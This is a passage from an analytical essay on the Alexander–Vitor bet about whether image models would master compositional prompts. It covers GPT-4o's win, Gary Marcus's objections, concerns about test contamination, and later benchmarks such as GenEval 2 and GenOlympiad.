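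How the model's predictions become the finished picture is less certain. According to the best guesses at the time, reported by the newsletter Interconnects, GPT-4o first predicts a rough image piece by piece, from the top left to the bottom right, and then passes it to a diffusion model, which starts from that image instead of from random noise. One of OpenAI's sample pictures suggests something similar. It shows a woman at a whiteboard, and the prompt specified a diagram on the board in which a transformer (the type of network behind language models) feeds a diffusion stage that produces the pixels. But the diagram is part of a demonstration picture, not a technical description, and OpenAI has not said that GPT-4o works this way.

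If the guess is right, the design could help with binding because one network both reads the prompt and plans the picture. Previously, ChatGPT rewrote the user's request and sent it to a separate image model. Interconnects blamed this separation for failures such as drawing an elephant when the user asked for none.

Autoregression alone can't explain the win, though. heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* compared the model with Google's Parti, which was also autoregressive but got only two of the five scenes in 2022, even by Alexander's generous count. GPT-4o probably also benefited from a stronger language model, more training and better data, but OpenAI has not published experiments that separate these causes. OpenAI has since moved on to a newer model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, which Willison (2026) was testing in April 2026.

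### Vitor's concession

When Alexander announced the result, even Marcus granted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had good grounds for claiming he had won on the bet's specific terms.

Vitor conceded the bet in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. He thought the terms had pointed in the right direction but that the five examples were a bit too easy. He admitted he had been too pessimistic about progress, "but not by a lot", and said he would have won if the deadline had been two years instead of three. The published tests are consistent with that. In June 2024 the highest score independent raters had given any model was 2/5, for DALL-E 3, and the first report of a pass came three months later.

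## What the win shows about compositionality

Alexander used the result to argue much more broadly in Astral Codex Ten that pattern-matching and "real understanding" are not fundamentally different. He was answering critics who often say that AI only does the first and will never reach the second. In his view, models move from matching shallow patterns to matching deeper ones, and people call it real understanding once the patterns are as deep as those humans can match. He added that humans are still much better at "a certain form of mental agency", but he considered this a large difference in degree, not in kind.

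The bet fits this account. DALL-E 2 followed a shallow pattern when it put the lipstick on the astronaut, while GPT-4o followed the prompt. But the account is hard to test, because Alexander can explain any failure by saying the model's patterns are not yet deep enough. The way models fail as scenes get more complicated is more informative.

### The prompt GPT-4o failed

Alexander reported one such failure himself. He asked GPT-4o for a picture of a fox wearing lipstick, holding a red basketball under its arm and reading a newspaper with a headline about his bet. A raven with a key in its mouth was supposed to be on the fox's shoulder, but GPT-4o put it almost an arm's length from the fox's neck, too far out for Alexander to accept the spot as a shoulder. He saw that this was a difficulty for his argument, because a smart human can complete "an arbitrarily complicated prompt", so models might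 keep improving and still lack something humans have.

Alexander explained the failure by analogy with working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. GPT-4o might be like someone who hears the prompt once and then has to draw it. He had noticed that models often fail at arithmetic where people do. People can multiply two-digit numbers in their heads but not three-digit ones, and models have the same limit. He admitted that he couldn't prove his explanation, and that the model has access to the prompt the whole time. One reader explained the arithmetic more simply, saying that sums with three-digit numbers are rarer in the training data.

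Readers also doubted that humans can complete arbitrarily complicated prompts, since nobody would draw a 10,000-word description without a mistake. Another reader replied that a person with enough time and an eraser could keep going, just as a laptop can in principle run any computation despite its finite memory. This matters for Alexander's thesis because the difference between people and a model that loses track after a dozen details could be one of degree if people also make more mistakes with each added detail. It may be a difference in kind if people have a general method that fails only when they run out of time or attention.

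Alexander expected the problem to go away once AI could plan, for example by drawing part of the picture, checking the prompt and then drawing the rest. He thought developers might add the necessary skills by hand, or the skills might emerge from scaling and training.

### Marcus's reply

Marcus responded the next day. He agreed that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2 and gave his own example of a scene it drew correctly, a scientist at a nightclub balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee. But Alexander's post had begun by describing the bet as about whether AI would "master image compositionality", and Marcus denied that a few successes show mastery. He accused Alexander of a motte and bailey, that is, of proving a modest claim and then declaring victory on a bolder one.

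To show the difference, Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five figures lined up on a stage in this order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel. GPT-4o also misread its own picture when Marcus asked it to find the errors. He wrote that he found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour.

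Marcus was looking for failures, so his examples show that failures were easy to find, but not how common they were. His standard was also stricter than the bet's. A model that draws a scene correctly one time in ten has about a 66% chance of failing four times in a row, but a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in the ten attempts the bet allowed. But all four pictures had similar errors, which suggests a consistent weakness and not just bad luck.

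It is less clear that the weakness is in understanding the prompt. A bear with three heads falls under compositionality because it has an unusual number of parts, but a model could understand the request and still be unable to draw it. One reader of Alexander's blog noticed that GPT-4o's pictures of watches nearly always showed ten past ten, as watches in advertisements do. When the reader asked instead for code that would draw a watch, the hands were still wrong but no longer defaulted to ten past ten. The reader concluded that the problem was in making the picture.

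Marcus had made the same basic objection in June 2022, in reply to Alexander's test of old GPT-2 prompts on GPT-3. He argued that the question was whether "the general phenomena" still failed, not whether the specific prompts did. Alexander had partly allowed for this in that test by trying a similar example alongside each GPT-2 prompt. In the 2025 post, he tried only one new prompt, the one about the fox and the newspaper, and GPT-4o failed it.

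Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten that his post had already dealt with everything in Marcus's reply except data contamination, because it had discussed the failed fox. He had disclosed a failure much like those Marcus found. His wider thesis also rests on a series of failures that later models overcame, as well as the five pictures. But the working-memory explanation was only a guess, so Marcus's point about general ability still stood.

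Marcus ended by forecasting that people will still easily find such failures at the end of 2027 because of "limitations inherent in LLMs" (the large language models behind systems like ChatGPT). Finding them then would confirm his prediction but not his explanation, since the failures could also come from too little training or from weaknesses in the part of the system that draws the image.

### Whether GPT-4o had seen the test

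The five prompts had been public for three years when GPT-4o drew them. Marcus argued that any public prompt can end up in the training data, and that a company can hire contractors to produce examples that fix a known failure. Either would make success on those prompts weak evidence of general ability.

Alexander doubted that the bet was important enough for anyone to train a model on it. He also thought that written discussion of the prompts would not help much, because the obstacle was the models' tendency to draw plausible scenes, not the grammar. As far as he knew, no human artist had drawn the five scenes correctly for a model to learn from. A reader objected that GPT-4o learns from text and images together, so a comment explaining that the fox should wear the lipstick might help after all. Publicity alone was evidently not enough for DALL-E 3, which still failed three of the scenes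 more than a year after Alexander published them.

Alexander's main answer was that GPT-4o does as well on new prompts that are about equally hard. He linked to one example, probably his reply to a reader who had proposed a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit that wears eyeshadow. He posted GPT-4o's picture, and the reader found it convincing. Another reader got a good picture of a stained-glass elephant in mascara, holding a football above its head while talking to a pirate. A third tried slightly altered versions of two prompts Marcus had used in 2022. GPT-4o drew the coloured blocks in the correct stack, and it drew a horse riding a cowboy.

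These successes make it unlikely that GPT-4o had memorised pictures of the five scenes. They are weaker evidence against special training on similar scenes. The diver, rabbit and eyeshadow replace the astronaut, fox and lipstick, so a company that had trained its model on many variants of the fox prompt would get the same result. Readers also chose which pictures to post.

A proper control would need dozens of new prompts, written by someone with no stake in the result and kept secret until the test. Some should change only the objects, and others should use relations and sentence structures that the original five lack. An older model should perform about as well on the new prompts as on the originals. Raters should judge all the pictures without knowing which prompts are new. Even so, five originals are too few for a precise comparison, so the success rate on the new prompts would be more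 informative than the gap between the two sets.

Developers can also check the training data directly. *UniEvo-VL* (2026), which describes a method for improving image models, screened its training prompts against the test prompts and found no matches. Its checks also covered prompts that described the same objects, counts, attributes and relations in different words. Only OpenAI could run such a check on GPT-4o.

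### Vitor's view

After conceding, Vitor, who had found the five examples too easy, still considered compositionality one of the main struggles of current AI. He saw the same weakness in language models when they have to follow several narrow, competing instructions. For example, when he asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to add a small feature to a script, it explained its changes well but returned a script that was half the original length and did not run. Vitor granted that better prompting or external memory could fix this, but suspected that similar problems would reappear wherever developers had not trained them away. He thought companies were polishing existing abilities quickly while progress on fundamentals slowed, and that "truly solving the issue" was still very far off.

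One anecdote about a 2025 model cannot establish that, and Vitor's claim has some of the same flexibility as Alexander's. If every fixed failure counts as polish, no amount of progress will show that the fundamentals have improved. Tests with new, steadily harder prompts are a better way to judge between the two claims.

### Harder tests and newer models

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, built a test of this kind. They first had people judge pictures made for GenEval, a popular benchmark of 553 simple prompts, instead of relying on its automatic scoring. The best model got 96.7% right. They then wrote 800 harder prompts, 100 at each length from three to ten elements, where an element is an object, an attribute (including a number) or a relation. Templates combine the elements mostly at random, which produces requests such as a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo.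 A picture counts as correct only if it gets every element right.

| Model | GenEval, whole prompts correct | GenEval 2, elements correct | GenEval 2, whole prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 33.7% | 2.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 92.8% | 69.7% | 19.0% |
| Flux.1-dev | 95.3% | 80.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen-Image | 94.8% | 85.3% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 96.7% | 84.4% | 32.3% |

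These are human judgments, and every model except Stable Diffusion 2.1 was given prompts that a language model had expanded. The researchers did not test GPT-4o's image generator. Contamination is unlikely to have raised the GenEval 2 scores much, since they tested the models before publishing the prompts.

Accuracy fell sharply as prompts grew longer, and was close to zero for the longest. Much of this drop could come from errors accumulating across elements. If each element is independently correct with probability a, a prompt with n elements is correct with probability aⁿ. For Qwen-Image, a is 85.3%, which gives a predicted average of 38% across the eight lengths, close to the actual 35.8%. A model would need to get 99% of elements right to succeed on 90% of ten-element prompts. This supports Alexander's idea of a difference in degree, since steady improvement on single elements would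 eventually produce correct scenes.

The four newest models did worse on ten-element prompts than the formula predicts. They averaged 76% or 82% on single elements, depending on whether a language model expanded the prompts, so they should have got 7% or 13% of ten-element prompts right, but they got almost none. Longer prompts contain more relations, and the models do especially badly on relations and counting. Kamath and colleagues also found that many of the wrong attributes were ones meant for another object in the prompt, so DALL-E 2's trouble with binding had not disappeared.

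The bet's scenes each have six or seven elements, counted the same way and leaving out the artistic style. Alexander's fox prompt has about thirteen, and Marcus's stage prompt has roughly fifteen, several of them rare in photographs. It is not surprising that GPT-4o could pass the bet and fail both longer prompts.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested newer models on 801 prompts chosen for their difficulty. These prompts set exact conditions, such as a compass needle that points at the setting sun, rather than adding more objects. An automatic judge first checks each picture against easy questions, and a picture that fails any of them scores zero. For many of the hard questions, the judge marks the relevant objects on the picture, and a program then checks them. The judge's verdicts agreed with people's on 95% of the questions in a sample. The table gives the percentage of tasks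 in which the picture met every condition.

| System | All tasks | Scenes contrary to common sense | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 (GPT-4o's generator) | 5.2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-Image-2 (ChatGPT Images 2.0) | 10.2 | 14.0 | 5.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 23.0 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 23.9 | 27.8 | 17.1 | 11.2 |
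| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 33.0 | 24.3 | 12.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 38.4 | 40.8 | 26.7 |

OpenAI's score nearly tripled between March 2025 and September 2026, but even the best image model failed about three quarters of the tasks. That fits Marcus's forecast so far, with a year still to go. The low scores are weak evidence about everyday prompts, however, because Hu and colleagues picked tasks that are hard for current models. Some tasks also require much more than compositionality, such as drawing a molecule from its chemical notation or drawing 23 dice that add up to 131.

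### Whether planning helps

The rewriting result is the best evidence for Alexander's forecast. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, worked out what the picture should contain and put it into the prompt, and GPT-Image-2.5 then drew it. The score more than doubled without any change to the image model. Tasks that need a calculation improved most, from 6.5 to 55.8, while the score on spatial tasks fell from 18.4 to 12.5. A written plan can specify how many dots each die should show, but the image model still has to put everything in the right place. A weaker rewriting model, PromptEnhancer-32B, made almost no difference, so the quality of the plan matters too.

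GPT-6 Astra did better still by writing a program that draws the picture, which gives it exact control over the number and position of objects. Its pictures were less attractive than GPT-Image-2.5's, and it had access to the internet. Its score suggests that many of the image models' failures come from difficulty with drawing rather than a limit on what neural networks can understand. This also weakens the second half of Marcus's forecast, because GPT-6 Astra is built on a language model.

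Rewriting a prompt is only planning, but Alexander also expected models to check their work, and researchers have built systems that do. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) describes an agent that checks each element of the prompt, writes instructions for editing the picture, and can submit an earlier version if a later edit makes things worse. *EPIC* (2026) also checks the picture against the prompt's requirements. It scored 90.0% on the original GenEval while running the image model only 1.65 times per prompt on average, though that benchmark is now too easy for the score to show much about complicated scenes.

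*Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports assembling a reference picture for each of the 800 GenEval 2 prompts, including those with ten elements. The researchers generated candidates with GPT-Image-1 and the first Nano Banana, then used both models to edit pictures that were partly right. Models from 2025 could therefore get much further through repeated drawing and correction than in one attempt. This does not show that they could have done it without people choosing the pictures.

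Alexander was therefore right that planning would help, but it has not solved the problem the way he predicted it would. Most of these gains also come from systems that people built by combining separate models, which is closer to adding the skills by hand than to having them emerge from scaling.

### Scale or design

The bet cannot show how much of the progress came from scale, because OpenAI also changed the training captions and the model design between DALL-E 2 and GPT-4o. Experiments that change only one thing are more informative, and they provide evidence that both scale and these other changes help.

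Google's Parti improved as it grew, which is good evidence that scale helps. But OpenAI's caption experiment for DALL-E 3 improved results without a bigger model. In Kamath and colleagues' test, expanding the prompts nearly doubled Flux.1-dev's share of fully correct GenEval 2 scenes, from 15.3% to 29.5%, without changing the model.

Size made almost no difference within the families of smaller models that Hu and colleagues tested. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of FLUX.2 klein both scored 2.9, and Sana scored 1.2 with 0.6 billion parameters and 1.0 with 4.8 billion. But these models fail nearly every task, so the test could easily miss a real improvement. Larger differences appear between designs. In *Nucleus-Image* (2026), scores for placing objects correctly on the original GenEval range from 0.22 for FLUX.1 Dev to 0.75 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.85 for Nucleus-Image, which uses only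 part of its network at each step. Those models also differ in their training data, and GenEval's automatic scoring is unreliable for newer models, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the effect of design.

Whether the win supports the scaling hypothesis therefore depends on what counts as a fundamentally new method. The bet is poor evidence for the hypothesis if better captions and a different way of generating pictures count, but it supports the hypothesis fairly well if they are ordinary improvements to large neural networks trained on more data, since no one had to build in explicit grammar rules or a hand-made model of the world. Alexander's original forecast was closer to the second view, because he expected a better language model, not simply a larger DALL-E 2, to fix most of the problems. Marcus has said his main claim in 2022 was that scaling up training data alone would not solve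 hallucinations and reasoning, and GPT-4o's success on the five scenes does not contradict that.
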